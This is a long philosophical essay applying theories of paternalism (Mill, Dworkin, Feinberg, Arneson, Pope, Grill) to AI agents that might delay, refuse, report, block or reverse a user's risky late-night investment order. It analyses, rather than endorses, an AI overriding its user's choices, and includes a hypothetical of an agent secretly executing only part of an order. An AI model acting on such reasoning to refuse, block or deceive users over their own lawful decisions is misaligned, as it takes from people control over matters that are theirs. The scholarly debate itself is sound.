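# Soft Paternalism, Hypothetical Consent and Ulysses Contracts as Justifications for AI Intervention

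## Paternalism and three appeals to a person's own will

Paternalism is interference with a person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent and for their own good. Standard examples are seatbelt laws, compulsory pension contributions and doctors keeping a diagnosis from a patient. Philosophers have argued over such cases since the nineteenth century. The debate now includes artificial intelligence because AI agents (systems that act on a person's behalf as well as answering questions) can move money, send messages and place orders, and can also refuse, delay or undo these actions.

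Suppose a saver tells such an agent at 1:30 a.m. to sell everything in a retirement fund and put the $60,000 proceeds into shares of a single small drug company that expects a trial result the next day. The agent does not place the order, and it might give one of three reasons. It could say that the saver is exhausted and has sent nine agitated messages in ten minutes, so this may not be a real decision. It could say that the saver would agree to wait if calm, or will be glad of the wait by breakfast. Or it could point to an instruction from March, in which the saver told it to hold any transfer above $5,000 after midnight, whatever the saver might say at the time. All three reasons appeal to the saver's own will, not to a claim that the agent is the better judge of how the saver should live.

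The case is close to what already exists. In May 2026 Robinhood (2026), an American brokerage, opened its platform to AI agents that customers bring from elsewhere. The agent trades from a dedicated account and can reach only the money that the customer deposits there. The customer is notified of every trade and can disconnect the agent with one tap. These controls protect the customer from the agent, but they do not cover an agent that holds back from what the customer wants. Robinhood states that it does not supervise, monitor or audit the agents, so whether one of them pauses at half past one is up to whoever built it.

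Developers' instructions to their models can support both complying with a user and intervening. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks its Claude models to respect a user's right to decide matters "within their own life and purview", and to voice any disagreement and then comply. It also asks them to care about the user's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic, and to avoid actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even on request. All of these instructions plausibly apply to the saver's order.

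### Mill's principle and the unsafe bridge

The classic case against intervening comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that society may use its power over a member of a civilised community, against his will, only to prevent harm to others. Nobody may compel him to act or refrain from acting because it would make him better off or happier, or because other people think it wise or even right. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* (1972) points out that what Mill called one very simple principle is really two: preventing harm to others sometimes justifies compulsion, and a person's own good never does. If the saver has no dependants, only the second claim is at stake.

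Dworkin also found two different arguments behind that claim. Most of Mill's text is a utilitarian calculation. Ordinary people know their own circumstances far better than anyone else can and care more about how their lives go, while outsiders rely on general presumptions that go wrong in individual cases, so compulsion usually does more harm than good. That argument depends on the facts, which are somewhat less certain when the outsider is an agent with ten years of someone's messages and bank records. Mill's other argument applies however much the intervener knows. Coercing an adult for his own good denies his standing as an independent person, and being able to choose is a good however unwise the choice.

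Mill allowed one apparent exception. If a man is about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe and there is no time to warn him, a public officer or anyone else may pull him back "without any real infringement of his liberty". For Mill, liberty means doing what one wants, and the man does not want to fall in the river. This permission applies only when the harm is certain, and the seizure takes the place of a warning that nobody had time to give. When there is only a danger of harm, Mill thought that only the person himself can judge whether his reason for taking the risk is good enough, so others should warn him but not stop him. He excepted children, the delirious, and anyone in a state of "excitement or absorption" that prevents the full use of reflection.

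A bet on a single share carries a danger of loss, not a certainty, and the agent has plenty of time to give a warning. By Mill's general rule, it should warn the saver and then place the order. It may do more only if the saver's condition at half past one counts as the kind of excitement covered by that last exception, and people make many decisions, including proposals of marriage, in some state of excitement.

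Dworkin retells Mill's bridge story in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* to separate two positions. The man at the bridge now speaks only Japanese, and a bystander who cannot make himself understood holds him back to find out whether he knows about the danger. If he does know and still wants to cross, even to kill himself, a soft paternalist lets him go. A hard paternalist thinks that one may sometimes stop him anyway. Dworkin's version differs slightly from Mill's, in which an officer acts on what the man surely wants. The bystander acts to find out what the man wants, and an AI agent that pauses to ask a question is acting more like the bystander.

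### Dworkin's three conditions

On Dworkin's analysis in the encyclopedia, one party acts paternalistically towards another when, by act or omission, it interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy without the other's consent, and does so only because it believes this will improve the other's welfare or in some way promote the other's interests, values or good.

Interference is the hardest of these to define. Threats, lies, withholding information that a person has a right to, and imposing requirements or conditions all qualify. But a father might doubt that one child can manage money and leave that child's share to a sibling, who is to spend it in the child's interest. The child had no legal claim to the inheritance, so it is hard to name the liberty the father took away. Dworkin's 1972 definition covered only interference with liberty of action. The later mention of autonomy matters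 a good deal for AI, because a conversational system can easily mislead people but can rarely restrain them physically.

The consent condition is met whenever the person has not consented, even if they have not refused. A husband who swaps his sleeping pills for cough medicine to keep his wife from harming herself meets it, even though she never objects because she never finds out. An agent would also meet it if it bought only a tenth of the shares and let the saver believe it had bought them all.

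As for motive, the word "only" causes trouble because an action can have several motives. When the Rhode Island Supreme Court upheld a law requiring motorcycle helmets, it reasoned that injured riders might cost the public money, although the legislature may have been thinking only of the riders. In *Paternalism*, Grill (2012) describes how to avoid this problem by applying the label "paternalistic" to reasons instead of actions, so that a single law can rest on a paternalistic reason and on other reasons. This approach suits AI products. A company that makes its agent pause before large trades may care about its customers and also fear that they will sue, and an appeal to the saver's own will defends only the first of these reasons.

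### Means, ends and two meanings of "soft"

Dworkin also distinguishes weak from strong paternalism. A weak paternalist will interfere with people's chosen means when those are likely to defeat their own ends, while a strong paternalist will also correct the ends. A weak paternalist may make a driver wear a seatbelt if he really prefers safety to convenience, but only a strong paternalist may make a motorcyclist wear a helmet if she really prefers the wind in her hair to a lower risk of injury. A weak paternalist may also restrain a man who jumps from a window believing that he will float to the ground, but not one who jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous.

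Some writers in bioethics treat "weak" and "soft" paternalism as synonyms, but the terms belong to different distinctions. Weak and strong paternalists disagree about whether one may correct only mistakes about means or also mistakes about ends. Soft and hard paternalists disagree about whether one may override a choice that is voluntary enough, a standard that the American philosopher Joel Feinberg developed. A driver who knows the accident figures and wants above all to be safe, but doesn't bother to wear a seat belt, gives a weak paternalist grounds to intervene and arguably gives a soft paternalist none. If a man in a manic episode gives away his house because he has come to despise possessions, a weak paternalist has nothing to correct, since the gift serves his end, but a soft paternalist may well stop him because of his illness.

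Even the line between means and ends depends on how broadly the end is described, as Cass Sunstein's *Behavioral Economics and Paternalism* (2013) shows. If a person's end is for life to go well, every intervention merely corrects the means, but if the end is to smoke this cigarette right now, nearly every intervention overrides it. The saver wants both a comfortable retirement and those shares tonight. An agent could present almost any refusal as help by choosing the broader description.

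Sunstein, a legal scholar who helped to popularise "nudges", also uses "soft" differently from Feinberg, whose sense of the word concerns the condition of the chooser. *Paternalism* (Arneson 1998) summarises the doctrine as holding that paternalism can be justifiable only when the person did not choose the restricted action in a substantially voluntary way. Sunstein instead applies the word to the measure. He prefers a continuum, on which an intervention is harder the larger the costs it puts on the chooser, but if he must draw a sharp line, he draws it at material costs. By that test, fuel-economy labels are soft and fuel-economy standards are hard. The economist Edward Glaeser uses the terms similarly in *Paternalism and Psychology*, where he counts sin taxes and prohibitions as hard and equates "soft" with "libertarian" paternalism.

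The same act can be soft in one sense and hard in the other. Seizing a man to keep him off an unsafe bridge is highly forceful, so it falls towards the hard end of Sunstein's continuum, but Feinberg counts it as soft if the man does not know the danger. A trivial fine on an adult who knows the risks of smoking and smokes anyway is near Sunstein's soft end, but Feinberg counts it as hard. A company that calls its product's interventions "soft" may therefore mean only that they are gentle, and a gentle intervention can still override a fully voluntary choice.

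### From informing to reversing

AI interventions range from showing a sentence on a screen to selling shares that someone has just bought. Those in the savings case are listed below, roughly from mild to severe.

| Step | What the agent does | Does it limit the saver's liberty? |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Gives the company's record and the odds of a failed trial | No |
| Warning | Advises strongly against the trade | No, if the warning is honest |
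| Delaying | Holds the order until nine in the morning | Disputed |
| Declining to help | Leaves the saver to place the order by hand | Disputed |
| Alerting someone else | Sends a message to the saver's sister | Disputed |
| Blocking | Locks the account against the order | Yes |
| Reversing | Sells the shares after the purchase | Yes |

Mill thought that the law could require a warning label on poison without violating liberty, since "the buyer cannot wish not to know" that it is poisonous. Dworkin takes the same view of rules that make lenders disclose their true interest rate. Some cases are debatable. Sunstein observes that selective disclosure steers people as well as informing them, and that graphic warnings can cause great distress. An agent that told only stories of ruin would be steering. If it made up a figure, it would be lying, which Dworkin counts as a clear case of interference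 even when the motive is kind.

The effect of a delay depends on its length and on what happens in the meantime. Mill wrote that a tax meant to discourage drinking differs "only in degree" from a ban, because the higher price is a ban for everyone who cannot pay it. A delay works similarly. If the trial result comes out at eight, an order held until nine is worthless to the saver, whereas a ten-minute pause that the saver can cancel makes almost no difference. Grossmann (2026), in *Paternalism and Deliberation*, notes that mandatory waiting periods are soft in Sunstein's sense because they leave every option open, but that Feinberg's criterion does not fully cover them because they also delay people who have already thought the matter through.

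Grossmann also tested whether delays replace harsher rules. Members of the American public set rules for a stranger who would choose how many of 25 boxes to open. Each box was worth $20, but opening one of them, chosen at random, would wipe out all the winnings. Every rule-maker could cap the number of boxes, and one group could also impose a day's wait. The option to impose a wait did not lead this group to loosen the cap, even though rule-makers expected people to take less risk after a day's thought. Within the group, caps were similar whether or not the rule-maker imposed the wait. The game is quite different from product design, but the result is a reason to doubt that developers who add a delay will stop using blocks.

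Whether declining to help is paternalistic depends partly on whether the saver has a claim to the agent's help, much as the case of the father's bequest depended on the child's claim to the money. The agent's openness also matters, because a concealed refusal would be a deception and would belong with the lies. Anthropic asks its models to make clear when they are not helping, and not to pass off deliberately poor work as their best.

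Grill discusses two accounts of interference, and the message to the sister counts as interference on only one of them. If interfering means restricting a person's choices, the message does not interfere, because the saver can still buy the shares. If it means substituting one's own judgement for the person's, the agent has interfered by deciding in the saver's place who should know about the saver's money. Both accounts presuppose some area that is properly the person's own to control, and Grill calls the boundaries of that area "largely an unsolved puzzle". Blocking or reversing the purchase is clearly interference, because locking the account removes the option to buy and selling the shares replaces the saver's decision with the agent's.

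An AI that limits someone's liberty for their own good needs a justification. Three possible justifications appeal to the person's own will. The first is that the present choice is not voluntary enough to deserve protection. The second is that the person would consent to the interference under better conditions, or will approve of it later. The third is that the person asked for it in advance, in a Ulysses contract, as Odysseus did when he told his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas. These justifications differ in how much the person has actually said. Odysseus gave an explicit instruction, whereas hypothetical consent, as Grill points out, is not strictly consent.

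*Positive Alignment* (2026) lists as an open question when an AI may, for the sake of a user's longer-term flourishing, constrain, redirect or resist what the user says they want. All three justifications are meant to answer this while leaving the final say with the user. Does an AI that relies on them respect the user's authority, or does it end up overriding the user's voluntary choices, which is hard paternalism?

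## Feinberg's distinction between soft and hard paternalism

*Harm to Self* (Feinberg, 1986), a book about criminal law, gives the most detailed defence of the idea that some choices are not voluntary enough to deserve protection. It starts from a difficulty for liberals like Feinberg. People resent being coerced by officials for their own good, but most of them also accept that nobody may buy certain drugs without a prescription, that a victim's consent does not excuse maiming him, and that a bystander may use force to stop someone mutilating himself. Feinberg hoped to justify both the resentment and most of the rules. He argued, case by case, that each rule is either unreasonable or defensible without hard paternalism, often because it protects people only from choices that are not really their own.

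A hard paternalist would let the law override even fully voluntary choices. Feinberg's soft paternalist lets the state prevent dangerous conduct that mainly affects the person himself only if the conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or if someone must step in temporarily to find out whether it is. Whether the choice is wise does not matter. Suppose a normally calm man who has been experimenting with drugs flies into a frenzy and grabs a butcher's knife to cut his own throat. Feinberg thinks stopping him is no more illiberal than stopping an attacker, because the frenzied desire is as foreign to the man as someone else's would be. Feinberg would have preferred the name "soft anti-paternalism" but reluctantly kept the usual one.

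### What makes a choice less than voluntary

Voluntariness comes in degrees. Feinberg's scale runs from "choices" that are hardly choices at all to perfectly voluntary ones. The lowest cases include being sent reeling by an explosion and sprinkling arsenic on one's eggs believing it is salt. A perfectly voluntary choice has none of the defects that any moral or legal rule ever takes into account.

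Feinberg lists many defects that can make a choice less than fully voluntary. The chooser may lack capacity because of infancy, delusion, severe intellectual disability or coma. Someone may have coerced him through a threat or very unequal bargaining power, or manipulated him by subtler means such as hypnotic suggestion. He may be ignorant or mistaken about the facts or the likely consequences. He may have reasoned badly, for instance by miscounting his drinks or forgetting an alternative. His judgement may also be temporarily distorted by fatigue, agitation, rage, depression, drunkenness, pain, a neurotic compulsion or a severe shortage of time.

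At 1:30 a.m. the saver is tired, agitated and short of time. These conditions alone do not make the order nonvoluntary because, as Feinberg noticed, hardly any choice would pass the whole test. A person who takes an aspirin chooses while in pain, someone who stops doing favours for a man who has wronged him may well decide in anger, and judges at a boxing match have only sixty seconds to decide. If a false belief about consequences always made a choice nonvoluntary, every losing bet would have been nonvoluntary from the start. So the saver's order does not become nonvoluntary merely because the shares later fall.

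Feinberg needed a standard of voluntariness between two extremes, both found in Aristotle. Aristotle's definition of voluntary action excludes little more than acts done under physical compulsion or in ignorance of the circumstances. It counts the acts of drunk and furious men as voluntary, which makes it too lax for deciding whom to protect. Aristotle's "deliberate choice" is the stricter extreme and requires time, information, a clear head and well-developed reason. Feinberg adopted that test in 1971 but later gave it up, because so few acts pass it that soft paternalists would interfere almost as often as hard ones.

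### Voluntary but unreasonable

To judge whether a risk is reasonable, one has to estimate how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, how likely the action is to achieve its goal, how much that goal matters, and whether there is a safer way to achieve it. Outsiders can check most of these, but they have difficulty judging how much climbing Everest matters to a climber, or how much writing a novel matters to someone who would give up two years' income to do it. Feinberg doubted that even the climber or the novelist could calculate this.

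Feinberg thought it unreasonable to smoke or to drive without a seat belt, but he also thought that thousands of rational, responsible people do both. He therefore separated unreasonable choices from irrational ones. An irrational choice, in his sense, is the kind a severely impaired person makes, based on a delusion or on means wildly unsuited to the end, and it usually isn't voluntary. An unreasonable choice may just reflect preferences that other people don't share, and calling it foolish presupposes that the person who made it is competent.

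Some people even prefer to live riskily. They know that prudence tends to bring better results in the long run, but they find it dull. Feinberg counts their bets as voluntary, even if they do not deliberate over each one, because the bets express their settled character. He thought that coercing such people because their goals do not seem worth the danger would deny their autonomy altogether. If the saver's records showed ten years of late-night bets, most of them lost and none regretted, an agent would struggle to justify stopping another one on soft paternalist grounds.

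Hard and soft paternalists disagree only about unreasonable risks that a person has assumed voluntarily. Both leave reasonable risks alone, and both may intervene when a risk is unreasonable and the person has not assumed it voluntarily.

Unreasonableness can still be evidence that a choice is not fully voluntary. Perhaps the saver wants a quick gain to pay a tax bill and does not know that the tax office would accept instalments. That ignorance makes the choice less voluntary, and an agent has good reason to point it out. If the saver hears about the instalments and still wants the shares, Feinberg's soft paternalist must allow the purchase, unless the preference is so bizarre that it suggests insanity. The soft paternalist may not demand a more voluntary choice on the grounds that the goal seems unworthy of the risk, since the test of voluntariness would then depend on the outsider's values.

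### Why the standard is "voluntary enough"

Feinberg's solution was to require that riskier conduct be more voluntary. If someone is about to spread cherry jam on his toast thinking that it is strawberry, a friend may mention it but should not seize the knife. If he is about to put arsenic on his eggs, the friend must find out whether he knows. A drunk who is about to jump into a shallow, icy pond that he takes for a warm pool deserves a warning. If he is heading for a stream deep enough to drown in, a bystander should question him carefully before letting him go on. Probability matters as well as severity, so a 50% chance of serious injury calls for a stricter test than a 20% chance.

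Irreversible harm also raises the standard, since a mistake about voluntariness can't be corrected afterwards. Feinberg's example is a person who wants to start taking heroin and can afford a lifetime's supply. If he believes he can settle at a stable dose, when he will in fact need ever larger ones, he does not know what risk he is taking. If he knows the facts but grasps them only dimly and abstractly, his choice may still fall short of the standard, and visiting some advanced addicts might help. If he fully appreciates the facts and still wants the drug, his choice is voluntary even by the strict standard.

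The standard also depends on the background. A prisoner nine years into a fifty-year sentence is offered release in a year if he spends that year as the subject of a dangerous medical experiment. Compared with someone outside prison, he has almost no choice. But if we take his imprisonment as given, his consent may be perfectly good, provided nobody has drugged, threatened or misled him. Feinberg thought the right comparison depends on the purpose of the inquiry. Similarly, if the saver works nights and makes every financial decision at 1:30 a.m., being tired at that hour is not an abnormal condition.

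This can look like a disguised form of hard paternalism, because the amount of harm affects whether a choice counts as voluntary enough. Feinberg replied that the soft paternalist still aims only to prevent harm that people have not truly chosen to suffer or risk, and takes more care to avoid error when an error would harm them more. This reply justifies checking a choice more carefully when the stakes are higher, but it less obviously explains why the same tired, well-informed choice should be voluntary enough to risk $600 but not $60,000.

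### A patient who asks for a harmful drug

A short dialogue in Feinberg's 1971 essay on the subject, which he reprints in *Social Philosophy*, shows what the theory permits in practice. A Mr Roe asks a Dr Doe for a drug, and the doctor refuses because it will harm him. Feinberg gives Roe three possible answers.

If Roe says that the doctor is wrong and the drug is harmless, the state backs the doctor. Roe has not chosen to swallow a harmful substance, because he doesn't believe the drug is harmful, and refusing him the drug protects him from his ignorance. A warning would have been enough for Mill's man at the bridge, who presumably would have believed it. Roe has heard the doctor's accurate warning and rejected it, so the refusal can last as long as his error does. That gives the expert considerable power, which Feinberg limits to questions of medical fact. In *Harm to Self* he adds a possible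 exception for a mystic who values drug-induced trances and regards physical health as a distraction. A special board might hear such a case, if the procedure were not too cumbersome.

The saver may or may not be in Roe's position. A saver who thinks the company already sells three drugs, when it sells none, is mistaken about a fact that anyone can look up. But if the saver thinks tomorrow's trial will succeed, that is a forecast, and an agent that disagrees has no laboratory result to show that it is wrong.

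Roe may answer instead that he wants to be harmed. He has the facts right, but the wish is so odd that Feinberg presumes something is wrong with his powers of reflection. The state may withhold the drug while someone investigates. Feinberg thought it unlikely, but if the investigation finds no derangement, severe depression or similar condition, and Roe convinces an impartial panel that the choice is his, the state must stop interfering.

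Feinberg was troubled most by Roe's answer that the drug's pleasure is worth the damage. If the drug gives an hour of mild euphoria followed by a violently painful death, the bargain is so bad that we may presume Roe isn't choosing voluntarily. If the drug resembles nicotine, with a grave risk of disease after twenty or thirty years, we can't presume this, because many normal people accept that risk. The state may then give Roe the ugly medical facts, and perhaps tax the drug or make it less attractive, but it may not ban it. By banning it, the state would be telling Roe that its judgement of what is worthwhile counts for more than his own.

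### Stopping to find out and stopping for longer

The dialogue depends on two permissions that are easy to confuse. Reasonable doubt about whether a dangerous choice is voluntary is enough to justify temporary interference, but lasting interference requires a finding that the choice is not voluntary. In Feinberg's clearest example, a man who is drunk and badly informed agrees to another person's dangerous proposal, and others may block the deal. The next morning, sober and well informed, he agrees again, and the soft paternalist no longer has a reason to stop him.

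General experience can give grounds for doubting that a dangerous act is voluntary. People who cross unsafe bridges or eat arsenic more often do so by mistake than on purpose, so a rescuer may assume a mistake until he learns otherwise. If a man is about to chop off his hand with an axe, anyone may stop him by force on the same assumption, and a tribunal can investigate afterwards. In the early text, Feinberg first required the man to prove that he was calm, competent and free, then wondered whether that was too much to ask. By 1986 he had decided that this requirement would show little respect for the man's autonomy. Evidence that the act is voluntary may come from any source, and even a bad reason helps to show it if it makes the act intelligible.

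When general experience supports no presumption, the size of the danger can justify an inquiry. In his early text, Feinberg presumes that a wish to die is nonvoluntary until someone shows otherwise. He changed his mind in *Harm to Self*, where he says that people kill themselves for such varied reasons that the intention alone probably supports no presumption, but that a rescuer may still intervene because death is grave and final. Late-night bets on single companies probably support no presumption either, since plenty of people make them deliberately. An agent that delays the saver's order to ask a question would have to justify the delay mostly by how much the saver stands to lose.

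Feinberg's formula sets no time limit on temporary interference, but its purpose implies one, since the intervener must stop once it is clear whether the choice is voluntary. His examples conveniently involve choices that can wait. The man with the axe can still cut off his hand next week, and the other man can probably still cross the bridge, but the saver's order is worthless once the trial result is out. If the agent is still deciding whether the order is voluntary when the result comes out, its temporary interference has permanently blocked the choice without any finding that it was nonvoluntary.

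### The argument from personal sovereignty

None of this yet explains why a voluntary choice should win when it is plainly bad for the person. Feinberg's answer is an analogy with independent states. Premise by premise, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every adult above a minimum threshold of competence has a right to govern himself, and greater intelligence or wisdom above that threshold brings no greater right.
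2. The right covers a domain, which includes his body, his privacy, his property and the decisions that directly and chiefly affect only his own interests.
3. Within this domain the right is sovereign, so nobody may weigh it against his own good.
4. The right protects his own choices, and a choice that is not voluntary enough is not his own.
5. Others may therefore stop a nonvoluntary choice, or pause a doubtful one to check it, but may not override a voluntary choice for his own good.

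The threshold matters a good deal when the other party knows more. Self-government doesn't require a clever person's extra ability, so by the same reasoning an agent gains no authority over the saver by understanding drug trials far better. As for the domain, Feinberg admits that nearly everything a person does affects others in some way. He still thinks that a hard-working bachelor who drinks himself to sleep every night is within his rights if he neglects no duty and endangers nobody, even though he saddens his colleagues and fails to improve his talents.

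The third premise is the most demanding. Feinberg argues that one cannot excuse interference with a person's own affairs on the grounds that it is small. A single foreign fishing boat in a country's waters violates its sovereignty just as a squadron of fighter jets over the capital does, though the jets are a far more serious matter. A liberal who doesn't mind seat-belt laws would do better to limit personal sovereignty to the important decisions in life. That limit does little for the saver, because what to do with one's whole retirement fund is an important decision on any plausible account.

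Feinberg contrasts his view with three other ways of relating a person's right to choose to that person's good.

| Relation between the right and the good | What it implies for a calm, informed saver who still wants the shares |
|---|---|
| They always correspond, or so nearly always that policy should assume so | Nobody may interfere, because interference would do more harm than the bet |
| They usually correspond, and the good has priority when they conflict | Others may stop a bet that is bad for the saver |
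| They usually correspond, and the right has priority when they conflict (Feinberg's choice) | Nobody may interfere, even if the bet is bad for the saver |
| They usually correspond, and neither has priority when they conflict | Others must weigh the likely loss against the interference |

Feinberg finds it implausible that choosing for oneself always turns out best, and he reads Mill as sometimes tempted by that claim. Giving priority to a person's good, or weighing it against the right to choose, means that right is not sovereign. To defend putting the right first, Feinberg asks readers to imagine being the person others want to stop. If they are wrong about a fact, they will welcome the correction. If the dispute is about what is worth risking, they will not want someone else's values to replace their own. They may even regret the choice later without wishing that somebody had prevented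 it.

Feinberg is appealing here to attitudes he expects readers to share, and he admits that he cannot prove the doctrine. The appeal has little force for a reader who looks back on a ruinous night and would have been grateful for a locked account.

### Outside the criminal law

Feinberg asked what legislators may punish, so his conclusions do not automatically apply to a private AI assistant. Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, points out that Feinberg singled out the criminal law because its penalties and official condemnation coerce people in a way that differs in kind from a tax. Feinberg allowed governments to tax cigarettes partly to protect smokers from themselves. Arneson, who rejects Feinberg's case against hard paternalism, also finds no settled answer in Feinberg's work on whether a private person may lie to a friend about the dangers of smoking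 to make her quit.

There are still grounds for extending Feinberg's account beyond the state. Feinberg says that "anyone else", as well as a policeman, may stop the man with the axe, and sovereignty over one's own life would mean little if it held only against the state. But this sovereignty does not oblige other people to help. For Feinberg, a person has a right to a sterilisation provided a surgeon is willing to perform it, because the surgeon also has a domain of personal sovereignty. It is doubtful that an AI agent has a comparable domain, though the company that runs it may claim some freedom to decide which services to offer. It is therefore harder, on Feinberg's principles, to fault an agent for declining to place the saver's order than for locking the saver's account.

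Feinberg also weakened his own position. *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism* (Pope, 2002) traces the change to *Harmless Wrongdoing* (1988), the last of the four volumes, in which Feinberg concedes that paternalistic reasons have "at least some weight, however slight". He now thought that giving them no weight was too extreme to be plausible, and he retreated from what he called bold liberalism to a cautious version. Pope, who defends hard paternalism, concludes that Feinberg came to weigh autonomy against a person's good, which he had refused to do two years earlier. Feinberg called the concession trivial and thought paternalistic reasons would rarely, if ever, be weighty enough to override a voluntary choice.

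That may well be true of prison sentences, which a slight reason could hardly justify, but it is less clearly true of what an assistant can do. A ten-minute hold that the saver cannot cancel is a very small interference, and a slight reason might outweigh it even if the saver is calm, informed and certain. The 1986 comparison with the fishing boat ruled out that kind of trade-off, but if a person's own good has any weight at all, someone has to weigh it against the interference.

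## Whether voluntariness can carry the distinction

Suppose the saver places the same order on Monday and Tuesday nights but is slightly more tired on Tuesday, so that Monday's order is just voluntary enough and Tuesday's just falls short. On the view Feinberg took in 1986, the saver's own good is no reason to block Monday's order but a strong reason to block Tuesday's. Arneson doubts that such a small difference can matter so much. He describes the soft paternalist as fighting a war on two fronts, because some opponents would protect even Tuesday's order and others would sometimes block even Monday's.

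### Opponents who would protect impulsive choices

Hard antipaternalists would protect the order on both nights. They think nobody may stop a competent, uncoerced adult for that adult's own good when the act wrongs no one else, even if the adult is tired, mistaken or careless. Arneson does not defend this view, though he once tried to defend something close to it. He thinks Feinberg dismissed it too quickly.

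Feinberg's own comparison between persons and states seems to count against his reliance on voluntariness. A sovereign nation may base its economic policy on delusions. If the United States sent troops into Mexico to stop the government from adopting domestic policies based on demonstrably false theories, it would plainly violate Mexico's right to govern itself. Arneson argues that if personal sovereignty works the same way, it should protect people's choices whether or not they are voluntary enough.

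The comparison partly supports Feinberg. If someone forged a decree in the Mexican president's name, a neighbour who intercepted it would not be overriding a decision of Mexico's, because Mexico had not made one. Similarly, an order that a thief sends from the saver's phone is not the saver's decision, and perhaps neither is one that the saver sends under hypnosis. But governments often act in haste, in anger or on bad information, and we still treat those decisions as theirs. The analogy therefore supports a much shorter list of defects than Feinberg's.

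Feinberg also held that nonvoluntary choices are not genuinely the chooser's own, which Arneson calls an exaggeration. A man who decides on impulse to race his car along a foggy road may be acting entirely in character. He may like being that kind of person and stand by the decision even after a crash. Feinberg partly allowed for this when he counted the bets of people who enjoy living riskily as voluntary. But if a choice can be voluntary because it fits someone's character, it is less clear why haste or poor reasoning should make it nonvoluntary.

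Arneson points out that Feinberg can't fault hard antipaternalists for letting people ruin themselves for nothing, since he would let them do so too if they acted voluntarily enough. Grill (2010), in *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons*, offers a better reply to hard antipaternalists. Even they must allow others to stop small children, or people at gunpoint, from harming themselves, so they already accept that incompetence and duress matter. They disagree with Feinberg only about how many other defects in voluntariness matter. This makes Feinberg's position look less like an unstable compromise, but it doesn't show that he drew the line in the right place.

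### Opponents who would prevent voluntary harm

Arneson also uses a law that Feinberg discussed, which requires people to wear bright red in the woods during hunting season. Feinberg could defend it without hard paternalism. Some walkers would otherwise put on deer-coloured coats without thinking, and the law protects them from a risk they haven't really chosen. Public hospitals would also have to treat some of the wounded, and a hunter who accidentally shot somebody would suffer for it.

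Arneson removes these reasons one at a time. He supposes that everyone who enters the woods knows the danger, and that some young adults wear risky clothes for the thrill. In his example, the state makes them buy insurance that covers the cost of any injury, and the hunters take due care and feel no guilt if they shoot one of these "young fools". Arneson still finds the law obviously sensible, and concludes that the harm to the walkers themselves is enough to justify it.

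This persuades only readers who share his reaction, which may come partly from thinking of real hunting seasons, where the other reasons still apply. Grill has an example that depends less on finding someone's choice foolish. A performer, fully informed and acting perfectly voluntarily, is about to attempt a stunt. The stunt also puts a passer-by at a small risk, which is almost a good enough reason to stop it. The risk to the performer's own health is a weak reason, but the two reasons together outweigh the performer's liberty. The performer may even agree about how much his health should count, and object only because he cares little about a stranger's safety and thinks others give it too much weight. On Feinberg's 1986 view, we should ignore the performer's health completely, which is hard to defend if even the performer thinks it counts.

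Arneson's hardest case for Feinberg is Tom, a young adult who wants to die because he has been disappointed in love or missed out on a job. Tom is not deceived or mentally ill, and he knows he would get over it. Feinberg must say that Tom has a right to end his life, and Arneson credits Feinberg for accepting this kind of result instead of insisting that no such choice could be voluntary. Arneson himself thinks people have a duty to make something worthwhile of their lives, and he argues that others may enforce it in extreme cases.

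In *Comments on Richard Arneson's "Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism"*, Edmundson (2005) grants that Arneson's proposal fits our intuitions about such cases. But the proposal relies on an ideal-regarding conception of a person's interests, on which those interests depend partly on an ideal of how to live and not just on what the person wants. Edmundson allows that this drawback may be worth accepting, though Feinberg thought it serious enough to be a powerful argument against paternalism. An agent that adopted such an ideal could no longer claim to appeal only to the saver's own will.

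Arneson also objects on grounds of fairness. Some people choose well, largely because of their genes and upbringing. A perfect chooser would gain almost nothing from paternalistic rules, while people who choose badly, who tend to have worse lives, could gain a great deal. A rule that protects every voluntary choice therefore tends to favour those who are already better off, and Arneson calls antipaternalism an ideology of the good choosers. This is a good reason not to assume that leaving people alone is neutral. But an agent cannot use the objection to identify which users choose badly, and a person who has chosen badly for years may still care a great deal about making their own choices.

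### Pope's charge of stretching

Feinberg looked for a justification for the hunting law other than hard paternalism, as he did for most rules that seem reasonable. Pope (2005), in *Is Public Health Paternalism Really Never Justified?*, argues that this seems to work only because Feinberg "stretches" soft paternalism to cover restrictions that are actually hard paternalism.

Smoking is one of the main examples in Pope's *Balancing Public Health Against Individual Liberty* (2000). One can defend restrictions on smoking by arguing that smokers do not choose autonomously, which is plausible for some smokers. But Pope argues that the state might be justified in limiting smokers' liberty even when their decision to smoke is substantially autonomous. Suppose a woman of forty knows the risks, has thought about them and smokes anyway. An official who wants to stop her could call her choice nonvoluntary,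 or admit to overriding it because smoking is bad for her. Pope wants the official to admit this so that others can debate the real reason.

Pope (2004), in *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws*, observes that hardly anyone objects to soft paternalism, so a writer who misclassifies a policy as soft may accept it too easily. A writer may also mistakenly dismiss a policy as hard when it only protects people from choices they did not make voluntarily.

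The charge that Feinberg stretches the idea of nonvoluntary choice is fair for some of his examples but not others. He did not stretch it to justify banning the drug that resembles nicotine. He came closer to doing so with the drug that kills Mr Roe after an hour of euphoria, because the main evidence that Roe's choice is not voluntary is that the bargain is so bad. Feinberg would have said that this is only a presumption, which Roe could in principle rebut. But if nobody could ever rebut it in practice, the state would be banning the bargain because it is bad.

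### A standard that rises with the risk

Pope's worry applies most generally to Feinberg's rule that riskier choices must be more voluntary. The rule is useful in cases like Grill's version of the unsafe bridge. Grill's walker wants to live, knows the general condition of the bridge, and is calm, attentive and intelligent, but she has made one small mistake. Onlookers who have studied the bridge more closely are sure that it will collapse. Her choice would probably be voluntary enough under a fixed standard, and the onlookers would have to let her fall. Feinberg's rule could allow them to stop her, because even a small mistake can mean that a choice is not voluntary enough when death is the likely result.

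Grill describes this as a compromise with consequentialism, which judges actions by their results. The walker's good cannot count directly as a reason for overriding her voluntary choice, but it counts indirectly by raising how voluntary her choice must be. Grill finds some of the implications absurd. A carefully planned suicide on philosophical grounds is, by his reckoning, five times as risky as a five-person game of Russian roulette, so Feinberg must require the choice of suicide to be more voluntary than the choice to play. Grill thinks the kind of liberty at stake and its value matter more.

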